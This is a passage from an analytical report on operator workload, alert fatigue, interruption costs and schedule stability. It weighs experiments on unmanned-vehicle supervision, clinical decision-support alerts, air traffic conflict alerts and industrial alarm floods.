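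More frequent prompts increased workload, as expected. Average utilization stayed above 70% for almost the whole mission when prompts came every 30 seconds, but passed 70% only briefly, near the start, when they came every 45 seconds. Yet Clare reports no significant difference in performance between the two intervals.

Clare takes this as support for the overload view. Operators who received more prompts intervened more often but performed no better, so each intervention must have helped less. That may be right, but another explanation fits equally well: a plan that is 15 seconds fresher may hardly matter, and operators may cope well at 75% utilization. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to keep the 30-second prompts and remove some of the operators' other work. If overload had been cancelling out the benefit of fresher plans, the 30-second missions should then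 go better than the others.

A comparison of 31 people over ten minutes could also miss a modest loss in performance. Still, the result is evidence against a sharp drop above 70%, since operators spent nearly an entire mission above that level without measurably worse results.

Results from the easier 20-minute missions seem at first to directly contradict the overload view. In that experiment, the simulator notified operators whenever it had a schedule at least 5% better than the current one, rather than at fixed intervals. Clare compared the 11 missions that covered the most ground with the 26 that covered the least. Operators in the high-coverage missions replanned more often, spent less time on each plan, and created 4.4 search tasks every two minutes, compared with 2.4 for the others. Utilization did not differ significantly between the two groups.

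This finding is consistent with the overload view, because the operators in these missions had time to spare. Their average utilization fell from about 60% at the start to 30% by the end. The finding does rule out the cruder claim that frequent replanning is bad in itself. It also suggests that the number of plans an operator opens is a poor warning sign without knowing how long each takes and what else the operator is doing. The comparison cannot show that replanning made those operators better, because skilled people may do more of everything, and faster.

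Results also depend on which part of the mission researchers measure. In *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Maere, Clare and Cummings found that more replanning was associated with more destroyed targets but worse tracking.

### Vehicles that wait to be noticed

High utilization can cause delays even before an operator runs out of time, because a busy person is slow to notice what needs doing next. These lapses of attention account for the longer waits that Donmez and colleagues found at high utilization. When they added the link between utilization and waiting to a simulation of operators and vehicles, the simulation reproduced the experimental data more accurately and gave better predictions for teams with a different mix of vehicles.

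Suppose a vehicle can work for two minutes before it needs a decision from the operator. If the operator turns to it after 5 seconds, it stands idle for 4% of the time. If the operator takes 30 seconds to notice, it stands idle for 20% (30 out of every 150 seconds), even though the decision itself takes no longer. When several vehicles are waiting at once, the operator can be fully occupied and still leave much of the fleet idle.

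The finding of Donmez and colleagues is the best support for the overload view outside OPS-USERS, and it may help explain the puzzling 2011 result. In OPS-USERS, a vehicle that finishes a task can start another from the approved list without waiting for anyone, so an inattentive operator does less harm there than in a system where vehicles stop and wait. However, the finding is an association, and some of the causation may run in the other direction, because an operator who handles every task slowly will have high utilization and will also reach each vehicle late.

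### How trying harder can make things worse

Clare's 2013 thesis contains a computer model of the operator and the fleet, including a feedback loop through which high workload can sustain itself. When the vehicles cover less ground than expected, the operator notices after a delay, trusts the planner less, and steps in more often to create search tasks and open new plans. Each intervention takes time, so utilization rises. Below 70% utilization, the extra guidance speeds up the search until the operator is satisfied. Above 70%, the model reduces the value of the operator's interventions, so the vehicles cover less ground. The operator sees this and intervenes even more, which raises utilization again.

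Two equations do most of the work:

search rate = (2.9 + V) × share of the area still unsearched

V = effect of interventions × effect of overload

The simulator divides the map into 4,150 cells. Without guidance, the vehicles search new ground at 2.9 cells per second, and V is what the operator adds. The effect of interventions ranges from −1 cell per second, for an operator who rarely creates a search task, to +2 for one who creates many. The effect of overload is a multiplier that stays close to 1 until utilization reaches 70%, then drops steeply to 0 at 100%. If the drop were a straight line, an operator at 85% utilization would get half the usual value from the same interventions.

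Clare ran the model twice and changed only the amount of other work. Utilization stayed near 50% in the first run and above 75% in the second, where the simulated operator, seeing poor progress, created more and more search tasks. From about 150 seconds into the mission, the value this operator added began to fall while the number of search tasks was still rising. Total coverage was lower than in the first run, although Clare notes that it did not fall dramatically.

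The tipping point in this run was near 80%, above the threshold of 70%, because a larger number of slightly less useful interventions can still add up to more. To take invented figures, four interventions at full value are worth 4, five at 90% are worth 4.5, and six at 60% are worth 3.6, so the total peaks at five. An operator can't easily tell which side of the peak they are on, since poor progress is the signal to do more in both cases.

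The model puts a ceiling on the damage, because its multiplier never falls below zero. A completely saturated operator adds nothing, and the fleet searches at its own pace. Solving the first equation for a constant V gives the share of the map that the vehicles have covered after t seconds:

C = 1 − e^(−(2.9 + V)t / 4150)

For a 20-minute mission, this gives coverage of 57% when the operator adds nothing, 65% at the value Clare estimates for an average operator (0.7) and 76% at the value for the best operators (2). Total overload would therefore lower coverage by about 8 percentage points for an average operator and about 19 for one of the best.

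Those figures probably understate the danger. The model tracks only the area searched, not the destruction of hostile targets. An overloaded operator might mislabel a target or fail to approve a launch in time, and nobody else in this system can label targets or approve launches. Clare acknowledges that overloaded operators may make mistakes that actively reduce performance, but leaves the question to later research. Clare also estimates that the operators with the least coverage slowed the search by half a cell per second. Oddly, the multiplier in the model means that overload would make these operators less harmful.

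### What the model's fit can prove

The 70% threshold comes from earlier studies, not from OPS-USERS, and Clare took the shape of the curve from Rudolph and Repenning's model of how accumulated interruptions can lead to disaster. Clare also tested thresholds of 50% and 90%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% moved the best rate of intervention from 4.5 to 6 search tasks every two minutes and improved performance only a little. So the exact threshold matters less than it might seem, at least for a fleet that can operate on its own.

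The model reproduced changes in workload poorly when Clare fitted it to the demanding missions of 2011. R², the share of variation a model accounts for, was 0.37 with prompts every 30 seconds and 0.36 with prompts every 45 seconds. In the 30-second missions, utilization rose during the first half and then declined, but the model showed the opposite. Clare attributes the poor fit to the model representing time spent on other tasks as a straight line, when that work actually came in waves. The model fit the easier 20-minute missions better, with R² values between 0.50 and 0.70.

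The model did much better on area covered, with R² values of 0.94 and 0.96 in the 2011 missions. These values are weaker evidence for the model than they seem, because coverage always climbs quickly and then levels off as unsearched ground runs out, so any model with that shape will fit well. In Clare's own results, the model matched the obedient operator's mission with an R² of 0.99 even when the operator's contribution, and with it the overload loop, was switched off.

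The model also reproduced the equal performance at the two intervals, which Clare counts in its favor. But the software had adjusted the model's values for several human characteristics, such as how quickly operators notice poor progress, to fit each set of missions. The match therefore shows only that an overload loop could have produced the 2011 results, not that one did. The model also gets the rise and fall of workload wrong, which makes it unreliable for judging what workload causes.

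The model's recommended pace is open to similar doubt. The model puts the best average rate at 3.5 to 5.5 interventions every two minutes, which Clare says agrees with earlier findings that prompts every 30 to 45 seconds gave the best performance. But those intervals amount to 2.7 to 4 prompts every two minutes, so the two ranges barely overlap. The model's figure also counts search tasks, not looks at a new plan. In the 2010 results, operators did best with prompts every 45 seconds, not every 30.

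### Young operators and ten-minute missions

The people in these experiments were not professional controllers. Participants in the adjustable experiment were aged 18 to 31, and more than half had taken part in an earlier experiment. About a third had some military background. The participants practiced with the simulator for about half an hour. Clare remarks that such operators are still learning the system while the experimenters measure them.

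Practice would probably make operators faster. If a review took 5 seconds instead of 10, the operator in the middle row of the table would be at 62% with prompts every 30 seconds, comfortably below the threshold. Clare found that operators sped up so little during a mission that the final model omits the effect, but the missions lasted only 20 minutes, too short to measure the effect of months on the job. Experienced controllers may also be better at deciding which prompts to leave alone.

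Short missions could understate the strain of frequent replanning. Most people can keep up an uncomfortable pace for ten minutes, but an operator who manages 75% utilization in a laboratory may not sustain it through an eight-hour shift. Hart's four-hour missions cannot settle this because the operators had so little to do. A ten-minute mission also has room for only 20 prompts at the shortest interval and five at the longest. Each mission has only a handful of hostile targets, so one lucky find can change an operator's score considerably.

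These limitations do not undermine the comparisons within an experiment. The 2011 participants worked at both intervals, so their youth and inexperience cannot explain why one interval made them busier than the other. But although forty-five seconds was a good interval for novices with this display, this planner and this amount of other work, there is no reason to expect the same figure in a hospital or a control room. A designer can reuse the calculation after measuring how long reviews take and how busy the operators already are.

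## The view that repeated and false alerts, not workload, reduce compliance

People also ignore requests that they have plenty of time to answer. A doctor who has seen the same harmless drug warning forty times may dismiss it as quickly on a quiet afternoon as on a busy one. This is usually called alert fatigue, a fall in response to alerts that comes with receiving many of them, or many uninformative ones. If a heavy load is the cause, a hospital should send fewer alerts or give its doctors less other work, but if useless alerts are the cause, it can remove them without otherwise changing the workload.

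Proponents of this view expect people to comply less when a smaller share of alerts is worth acting on, however busy those people are. They think speed matters because a system that checks for danger more often has more chances to raise a false alarm.

### How faster checking dilutes the alerts

Suppose that a monitoring system looks for a dangerous event that happens once a day. It always detects the event, but every check also has a 1% chance of producing a false alarm, independently of all the others. If the system makes n checks a day, the share of its alerts that are true is about

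share true = 1 / (1 + 0.01 × n)

| Time between checks | Checks per day | False alarms per day | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 144 | 1.4 | 41% |
| 1 minute | 1,440 | 14 | 6.5% |
| 10 seconds | 8,640 | 86 | 1.1% |

The faster system finds the event after 5 seconds on average instead of 5 minutes. But if each alert takes a minute to look into, the operator now spends about 87 minutes a day to find one real event. Ignoring the alerts would be reasonable if missing the event did less harm than losing that time, but it would be reckless if someone could die.

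A designer can avoid most of this by requiring two positive checks in a row before the system sends an alert. The chance that both are false is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. With checks every ten seconds, false alarms drop to fewer than one a day and about 54% of alerts are true, as long as the real event lasts long enough for the second check. The average delay is 15 seconds. Alerts from this system arrive sooner and are more likely to be true than alerts from one that checks every ten minutes and responds to the first positive result.

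The calculation changes when errors are correlated, as when a badly calibrated sensor tends to give the same wrong reading several times in a row. One check in a hundred is still false, but the false results now come in runs. If each sensor fault lasts five minutes and faults fill 1% of the day, or 14.4 minutes, there are about three faults a day. The system encounters the same three whether it checks every minute or every ten seconds. If it treats each run as one alert, about a quarter of its alerts are true at either speed. If it sounds a new alert at every positive check, the operator gets as many false alarms as before, in bursts of 5 at the slower speed or 30 at the faster one. Waiting for a second positive check no longer helps much, because the second check usually repeats the first one's error.

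In process engineering, a chattering alarm is one that repeatedly switches on and off. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre, attributes chattering to faulty hardware and missing filters. These filters include a delay before the alarm sounds and a deadband, a margin by which the reading must move back past the limit before the alarm resets.

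Warning people earlier has a similar drawback. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* (2026), a study of drivers, notes that an early alert leaves more time for the threat to disappear, which turns a correct prediction into a false alarm.

### False alarms, misses and the cry-wolf effect

Designers often accept false alarms deliberately. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a fail-safe approach in which designers set alarm thresholds very low so that the system misses as little as possible. In hospitals, too, safety leaders worried most about an alert failing to appear when it should, according to people who oversee alerts and were interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026). Clinicians in the same study said that false alerts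 had made them lose trust in the system, and that they ended up overriding most interruptive alerts, whether appropriate or not.

After many false alarms, people respond more slowly and less often, even when an alarm is true. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. One possible explanation is probability matching, in which people respond to roughly the share of alerts they expect to be true. An operator who did this with the one-minute checks above would respond to 6.5% of alerts. If true and false alerts looked alike, the operator would miss the real event on about 14 days out of 15.

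Misses should lower reliance instead, as with the ice warning in the cockpit. An operator whose detector often misses events has to keep watching the raw data, which takes attention from other work. Faster checking in the worked example therefore reduces compliance but gives the operator no reason to distrust the system when it raises no alert.

A drop in compliance can even improve performance on an operator's other tasks. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a tracking task that resembled flying while an alert helped them watch for nearby traffic. As the alert became more prone to false alarms, the pilots complied less and tracked better, presumably because they had more attention left for flying once they stopped reacting to every alert.

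Experimental results are mixed on how closely compliance follows the false-alarm rate. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), people watched road scenes for hazards with warning sounds to help them. When the system's errors included false alarms, they ignored the sounds whether its reliability was high or low. Some earlier driving studies found lower compliance with systems that gave more false alarms, while others found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. A few false alarms may be enough to make people stop complying, in which case making a poor system somewhat better would do little to raise compliance.

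### Looking for the effect among air traffic controllers

Controllers see a conflict alert when the software predicts that two aircraft will come closer than the rules allow. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for a cry-wolf effect in radar records of 497 alerts from five facilities. For each alert, they worked out whether it was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, how long that took, and whether the two aircraft came closer than the rules allow.

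Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. But controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not ignore true ones more often or respond to them later, and their aircraft did not lose separation more often. Controllers had often acted before the alert appeared.

The last finding probably explains the others. Controllers watch the traffic on their own displays, so they can see a conflict coming and quickly judge whether an alert is right. A false alert has little bearing on whether they should trust their own view of the next conflict. An operator who learns of a danger only through the alarm has no independent view to rely on.

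The result is also limited because a comparison of five facilities could miss a modest effect, and more than half of these alerts were true, a better record than any row of the table above. By contrast, in *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), expert reviewers classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in West African upper airspace as false. One cause was that the software misaligned aircraft positions from different sensors, a persistent error that a second check would not remove.

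Low response rates alone do not show a cry-wolf effect either. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined, many of which were very brief. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at US en route centers were nuisances. The estimate relies partly on how often controllers responded, so it cannot also be evidence that they were right to ignore the alerts they did not respond to.

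### Workload and repetition in primary care

Medicine offers far more data, but most of it is correlational. Researchers controlled how often the alerts were wrong in the experiments with pilots and drivers, but in hospitals and clinics they usually have to compare people who happened to receive different alerts.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) compared 112 primary care clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners) at a network of health centers in and around New York City. From January 2010 to June 2013, the software showed them 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and 326,203 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The reminders usually appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record.

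The researchers tested two explanations of alert fatigue. The first is cognitive overload, in which clinicians have too much to take in to pick out what matters. If so, they should accept fewer alerts when they have more work, more complex patients, more alerts per visit or more uninformative alerts. The second is desensitization, in which people get used to any alert, so acceptance should peak soon after a new one appears and then decline.

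Ancker and colleagues had more than a million alerts, too many to read and judge for informativeness, so they counted repeats, meaning alerts that the same clinician received about the same patient within the same year. For the typical clinician, repeats made up about a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug warnings. The table compares reminder acceptance rates for clinicians below and above the median on each measure.

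| Measure | Clinicians below the median | Clinicians above the median |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders per visit | 26.7% | 15.8% |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | 25.4% | 17.0% |
| Patients' number of illnesses | 23.5% | 18.9% |
| Visits per year | 20.6% | 21.8% |

After the researchers adjusted for other factors, acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeated reminders. These are relative changes, so an acceptance rate of 20% would drop to 14% in the first case and 18% in the second. The number of visits made no detectable difference. The link between acceptance and patients' illnesses narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment. The drug warnings showed the same pattern more weakly, but clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so the rate had little room to fall.

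These results support the view that uninformative alerts reduce compliance, but the lack of an effect from annual visits is weaker evidence against the overload view than it seems. Annual visits measure how much doctors work rather than how rushed they are. A part-time doctor and a full-time colleague who both have 15 minutes per patient are equally pressed for time when a reminder appears. In the MIT experiments, the relevant load was the share of each minute already occupied. The number of reminders per visit is closer to that measure, and it had one of the strongest links with acceptance.

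Arithmetic may also explain part of the link between repeated reminders and lower acceptance. For example, a clinician might get 100 reminders, accept 30 and decline 70 for good reasons, such as the patient refusing the vaccine. If half of the declined reminders come back once and the clinician declines them again, acceptance falls from 30% to 22% (30 of 135). Repeats now make up 26% of reminders, but the clinician is as attentive as before. The records are consistent with this explanation. When clinicians overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode 87.9% of its repeats. When they accepted it the first time, they still overrode 51.9% of the repeats, perhaps because they had already taken the recommended action.

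Unexpectedly, clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted reminders more often, at nearly twice the rate for each additional warning. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured difference between clinicians explains this, such as having patients who take many drugs. Unmeasured differences of that size could also distort similar comparisons, including those that fit the theory.

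Other research on volume is divided. A 2006 systematic review found that clinicians override 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts, a range Ancker and colleagues cite, but it found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden. A later study by Bryant and colleagues also found none. However, differences in hospitals' software, patients and rules could hide an effect on individual doctors.

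A small study of warnings about the blood thinner warfarin is more informative because expert reviewers judged which overrides were inappropriate. The only factor they could link to those overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time. This finding is also a correlation, but it does not have the arithmetic problem. It fits both views, because people spend time reading noncritical alerts and also learn from them to expect nothing important.

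### Whether alerts wear out with time

Ancker and colleagues found little sign of desensitization, but only six new reminders had enough data for them to track acceptance month by month, too few to rule out gradual desensitization in general. Acceptance of a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65 started high and then fell, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months before declining, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

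In *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2012), Embi and Leonard did find a decline in responses among 178 physicians whose record system alerted them when a patient might qualify for a clinical trial. According to Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials*, the physicians responded to about half of the alerts at first, and the response rate fell by 2.7% every two weeks. After 36 weeks it was around 35%.

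The study counted 907 alerts, only about five per physician in more than eight months, so the number of alerts can hardly have worn anyone out. Physicians may have learned that few of their patients qualified or wanted to take part, or the novelty may have worn off. They also had less reason to persist than Ancker's clinicians, whose reminders concerned care they were supposed to provide anyway. The physicians were randomly assigned to receive the alerts, but the decline is a trend over time, so anything else that changed during those months could have contributed.

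Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, analyzed 2.7 million drug alerts shown to 993 doctors at a hospital in Seoul over 18 months. The alerts appeared as a line of text under the prescription and did not interrupt the doctor. Doctors overrode 61.9% of them. The override rate began to rise more steeply after a year and was on average 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. It rose more among doctors who received more alerts.

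This could be fatigue that takes a year to develop. But the system also produced alerts at a higher rate after the first year, so the mix of alerts may have become less useful. Cha and colleagues did not judge whether the overrides were appropriate.

*Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care*, a 2026 report on a heart failure trial, describes a record system that showed 1,191 enrollment alerts to 216 clinicians. On the same days, those clinicians received a median of 28 unrelated alerts. They enrolled 23 of 145 eligible admissions. Enrolled patients had a median of two alerts before enrollment. The median for all patients was 12 until the researchers changed the rules and cut it to 6. Most of the later repeats were evidently for patients whom clinicians were not going to enroll.

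### When an override is the right response

A high override rate is harmful only if some of the overrides are wrong. Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat* reports on a study of more than 157,000 alerts to 1,718 outpatient providers in the Boston area. The providers overrode 52% of the alerts, and the researchers judged 53% of those overrides clinically appropriate. By that judgment, providers wrongly overrode about 24 of every 100 alerts.

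Clinicians can have good reasons to override drug allergy warnings. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018), a review of 69 articles, lists the reasons they commonly give: the patient had tolerated the drug before, the reaction needed only monitoring, the benefit outweighed the risk, or the warning was unimportant. Many systems warn about a whole class of related drugs, and many records list ordinary side effects as allergies. Clinicians were more likely to accept a warning when they rarely saw it or when it named the exact drug the patient was allergic to.

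Users who override an alert are not always rejecting it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which users overrode in 742 of 1,243 cases (59.6%). In 650 of those overrides, the reason they chose was that they would measure the pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient. The records of these choices cannot show whether they did. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) warns managers against assuming that an override means fatigue, inattention or unsafe care.

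Even a change in the response rate can be misleading. *A Closer Look at the "Right" Format for Clinical Decision Support* describes an alert that appeared 1.12 times per patient before a redesign and 4.92 times after it. Users clicked its link 0.67 times per patient in both periods. The click rate per alert fell from about 60% to 14%, which looks like severe fatigue, but it fell only because the alert appeared more often.

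The same problem affects one of the more encouraging results. Ancker and colleagues mention a children's hospital that removed irrelevant drug-interaction alerts, after which pharmacists overrode 86% of alerts instead of 93%. Suppose the pharmacists had been accepting 7 out of 100 alerts, and the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode. They would then accept 7 out of 50, an override rate of 86%, without having become more attentive. The hospital would still have saved them 50 interruptions. But to show that the remaining alerts worked better, it would need to know whether pharmacists accepted more of the alerts that mattered.

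Harmful overrides are rarer than unjustified ones because most prescribing errors injure nobody. Légat and colleagues found only one study of what happened to patients after clinicians overrode allergy warnings, and injuries were infrequent. But overriding can become automatic, leading clinicians to override even the occasional warning that could prevent a death. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes this as a habit, like approving requests without reading them. Because serious cases are rare, a hospital could have many clinicians with this habit and see nothing unusual in its injury figures for years.

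### Alarm floods

In a control room, one fault can set off hundreds of alarms within minutes, many of them technically correct. Engineers call this an alarm flood. IChemE Safety Centre puts the start of a flood at more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator, and its end at the point where the rate drops below five. Its guide sets these targets, drawn from industry standards:

| Measure | Target |
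|---|---|
| Average rate in normal operation | about 1 alarm per 10 minutes per operator console |
| Highest rate during an upset | no more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes |
| Time spent in a flood | less than 1% |
| Alarms by priority | about 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high |

The first target assumes that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the reading return to normal. The alarm-rate targets date from a 1999 guide by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), which released a fourth edition in late 2024, as Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports. Plants have struggled to meet them. A British survey from 2000 found an average of about five alarms per ten minutes, and Honeywell's *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) found that only about a third of 37 consoles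 met the target for normal operation.

Experiments support the upper limit better than the lower one. Uhack (2010), in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, had people run a simulated liquid pipeline and found a severe drop in performance between 10 and 20 alarms per ten minutes. Control Design's *How to Build a Better Operator* adds that performance was flat at 1, 2, 5 and 10. Alarms began to queue at 20. *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* tested 25 pipeline and refinery operators in one-hour sessions at rates from 15 to 30, and Control Design reports that long queues did not form until 30. These findings are causal because the experimenters set the alarm rates. However, they concern lack of time, so they support the overload view and provide little evidence about distrust.

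The best-known alarm flood preceded an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on July 24, 1994. A lightning storm had disturbed the plant that morning. A valve then stuck shut while the control system showed it as open, so liquid filled a vessel and overflowed into the flare system, which burns off waste gas. About five hours after the storm, a pipe in the flare system failed and released about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons. The explosion injured 26 people, none seriously. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published its official report in 1997.

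HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* describes a barrage of alarms throughout those five hours. The official investigation found that in the last 11 minutes, two operators had to recognize, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Shared equally, that is 125 per operator in ten minutes, more than twelve times the industry's current recommended limit. Many of the alarms were unnecessary, and the system displayed 87% of its 2,040 alarms as high priority, so the operators could not use priority to find the few that mattered. The unnecessary alarms did harm here mainly by taking up time, since even operators who fully trusted the system could not have read them all.

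On September 25, 1998, explosions at a gas plant in Longford, Australia, killed two people, injured eight and cut off Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing for the oil and gas industry, reports that operators there had routinely ignored alarms long before the explosions. There were usually 300 to 400 alarms a day, but 8,500 during one incident. The ordinary rate is only two or three times the recommended average and leaves about four minutes per alarm. The pipeline experiments suggest that people can keep up with far more frequent alarms, so lack of time probably does not explain why the operators ignored them on a normal day.

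## The view that changing people's assignments too often costs more than it gains

A new assignment is harder to ignore than an alarm. If dispatch software redirects a courier who is halfway to an address, the courier has driven that distance for nothing, must find a different parcel and may leave a customer waiting. Because every change wastes some time and effort in this way, frequent changes can waste more than they save, even if each new plan is better than the last and nobody is especially busy.

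Frequent changes also make more work for the people who approve plans. Suppose a supervisor checks a schedule of 40 tasks at 15 seconds per task, which takes ten minutes. Checking a revision takes another 30 seconds if it changes two tasks and the screen highlights them, but another ten minutes if it changes every task.

### How people lose their place

*Memory for goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002) treats an intention, such as delivering a parcel to number 12, as an ordinary memory that can be more or less active. The most active goal at any moment directs what the person does. A new goal competes with what remains of earlier ones, so the person must bring it to mind several times before it takes control, which takes time. When the person turns to something else, the goal begins to fade and newer goals become more active. To resume the old task, the person then needs a reminder, such as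 a half-filled form. The reminder works only if the person noticed it while thinking about the goal, before the interruption.

The model gives a goal's activation as

m = ln(n / √T)

where n is the number of times the person has brought the goal to mind and T is the time since they formed it, here in seconds. Someone who spends one second on a new goal, at ten retrievals a second, raises its activation to 2.3. If they don't think of it again, activation falls to 1.2 after ten seconds and 0.3 after a minute, so more than half of the decline comes in the first ten seconds. Longer encoding would make the goal easier to recover, but it would also leave a stronger memory to compete with whatever the person has to do next. People whose assignments change every few minutes may therefore have trouble with the new task as well as the old one.

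In experiments by Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues (2023), reported in *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts*, participants returning from an interruption did better when the next step was of the same kind as the last one they had done. This supports the idea that old tasks linger in memory. It suggests that the last step stayed active throughout the interruption and was not suppressed when participants left the task, which would have made the task harder to resume.

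Unlike an interrupted worker, a reassigned one may have no task to resume. An interrupted nurse goes back to the same patient, whereas a reassigned courier may never return to the first address. The courier still has to take in the new assignment and loses any partly finished work. Workers face the full difficulty of resuming a task when a planner takes it away and later gives it back, or when they have to fit an urgent job into the middle of another.

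### Measured delays and errors

*The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) reports experiments in which students programmed a simulated video recorder. Every few seconds, the screen switched to a different task, in which they followed a moving airplane symbol with the mouse. Their first click after an interruption took 1.55 seconds, compared with 0.95 seconds between clicks when they weren't interrupted. Longer interruptions caused longer delays. On the fitted curve, the delay rises from about 1.2 seconds after a 3-second interruption to 1.8 seconds after a 58-second one, and begins to flatten somewhere between 13 and 23 seconds. Students resumed at the wrong step 2% of the time after the shortest interruptions and 10% of the time after those of 38 or 58 seconds. Each of these experiments had only about a dozen students,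 but the shape of the curve fits the memory model well.

A much larger study found that interruptions of only a few seconds can make people lose their place. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, had 300 students repeat a cycle of seven small decisions in a fixed order, with the word UNRAVEL as a memory aid. Now and then the students had to type a few characters before continuing. Right after interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds, they went to the wrong step 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% at later steps. Interruptions of 2.8 seconds raised the rate from 2.0% to 4.3%. The students were no worse at making the decisions themselves, and the effect was gone by the second step.

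People can make more mistakes after longer interruptions. *The Impact of a Mnemonic Acronym on Learning* reports wrong steps after 22.3% of long interruptions and 6.8% of short ones. Timing also affects how quickly people resume. In *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, the delay ranged from 485 to 639 milliseconds depending on which step the interruption preceded. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) found that people resumed faster if they had a moment to prepare before the interruption, and more slowly if the visual cues had changed when they came back. A planner that redraws the whole task list with each update could therefore remove the cues that help people resume.

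For someone who changes tasks every five minutes, a delay of 0.6 seconds per change takes up only 0.2% of working time. Errors can matter more. If a wrong step takes two minutes to correct, four additional errors per 100 changes add an average of 4.8 seconds per change, or 1.6% of working time. That loss is modest for a packer who puts the wrong item in a box, but the same error rate could be intolerable for a nurse preparing injections. Most of the time that couriers or repair crews lose must come from things that weren't part of these experiments, such as travel, fetching tools and finding out what the last person did.

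### When interruptions become routine

People may adapt to frequent changes, although adapting can have its own drawbacks. In *Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance*, Radović, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned students doing a five-step task to groups with different interruption rates, ranging from 24 interruptions in total to 214. The table compares the groups' results.

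| Measure | 24 interruptions | 214 interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the first step after an interruption | 2.34 seconds | 1.68 seconds |
| Wrong steps after an interruption | 13.7% | 4.0% |
| Time per step in uninterrupted rounds | 1.05 seconds | 1.46 seconds |

Students who were interrupted frequently recovered faster and made fewer errors, but worked 39% more slowly in uninterrupted rounds. Radović and colleagues think the students were constantly preparing for the next interruption. A manager who measured the delay from an interruption by comparing recovery times with times in uninterrupted rounds would see it drop from 1.3 seconds to 0.2, and might conclude that staff had got used to the changes. However, more than a third of that drop came from students working more slowly when they weren't interrupted.

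This may help explain why earlier studies disagree. Radović and colleagues describe one study in which people took longer and made more mistakes with 12 interruptions per problem than with four, and another in which people resumed their task faster when interruptions came every 10 seconds instead of every 30. The first study measured people's performance on the whole problem, while the second measured how quickly they resumed.

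### Schedules that change too easily

A planner can also make far more changes than new information requires. Production planners call it schedule nervousness when a small change in the input causes a large change in the plan.

Suppose a workshop has orders for 50 units a week for eight weeks. A batch can contain up to 100 units, and the workshop doesn't split a week's order between batches. The planner schedules as few batches as possible, in weeks 1, 3, 5 and 7, each covering two weeks of orders. Then a customer adds one unit to the order for week 1, increasing total orders by 0.25%. The first two weeks now require 101 units, so the first batch can cover only week 1. Every later batch moves a week earlier, to weeks 2, 4 and 6, and the workshop needs a fifth batch in week 8.

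The workers who expected to run the machine in week 3 now have to come in in week 2. Suppliers must deliver parts early, which may disrupt their own schedules, and the supervisor has to check everything again. Making the extra unit on overtime, or taking it from stock, would have avoided these changes.

Optimization software is prone to nervousness, meaning frequent changes of plan, because many different plans can be almost equally good. For example, a van's clockwise and counterclockwise routes might differ by only 30 seconds over a day. A slight increase in traffic can make the slower route the faster one, and the software will then switch to it unless it accounts for the disruption of changing routes. Replanning more often gives it more chances to switch.

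### Measuring plan stability

Plan stability is how much of the old plan survives in the new one. Patrón and Birch (2009), in *Plan proximity*, measure the difference between two plans on a scale from 0 to 1:

D = (missing actions + extra actions) / (actions in the old plan + actions in the new plan)

Stability is then 1 − D. Missing actions are those the new plan drops, and extra actions are those it adds. Patrón and Birch count an action as preserved only if it belongs to the longest series of actions that appears in the same order in both plans. They object that an earlier measure by Fox and colleagues doesn't account for order, so "A then B" would count as identical to "B then A". Under Patrón and Birch's measure, D is 0.5 for those two plans.

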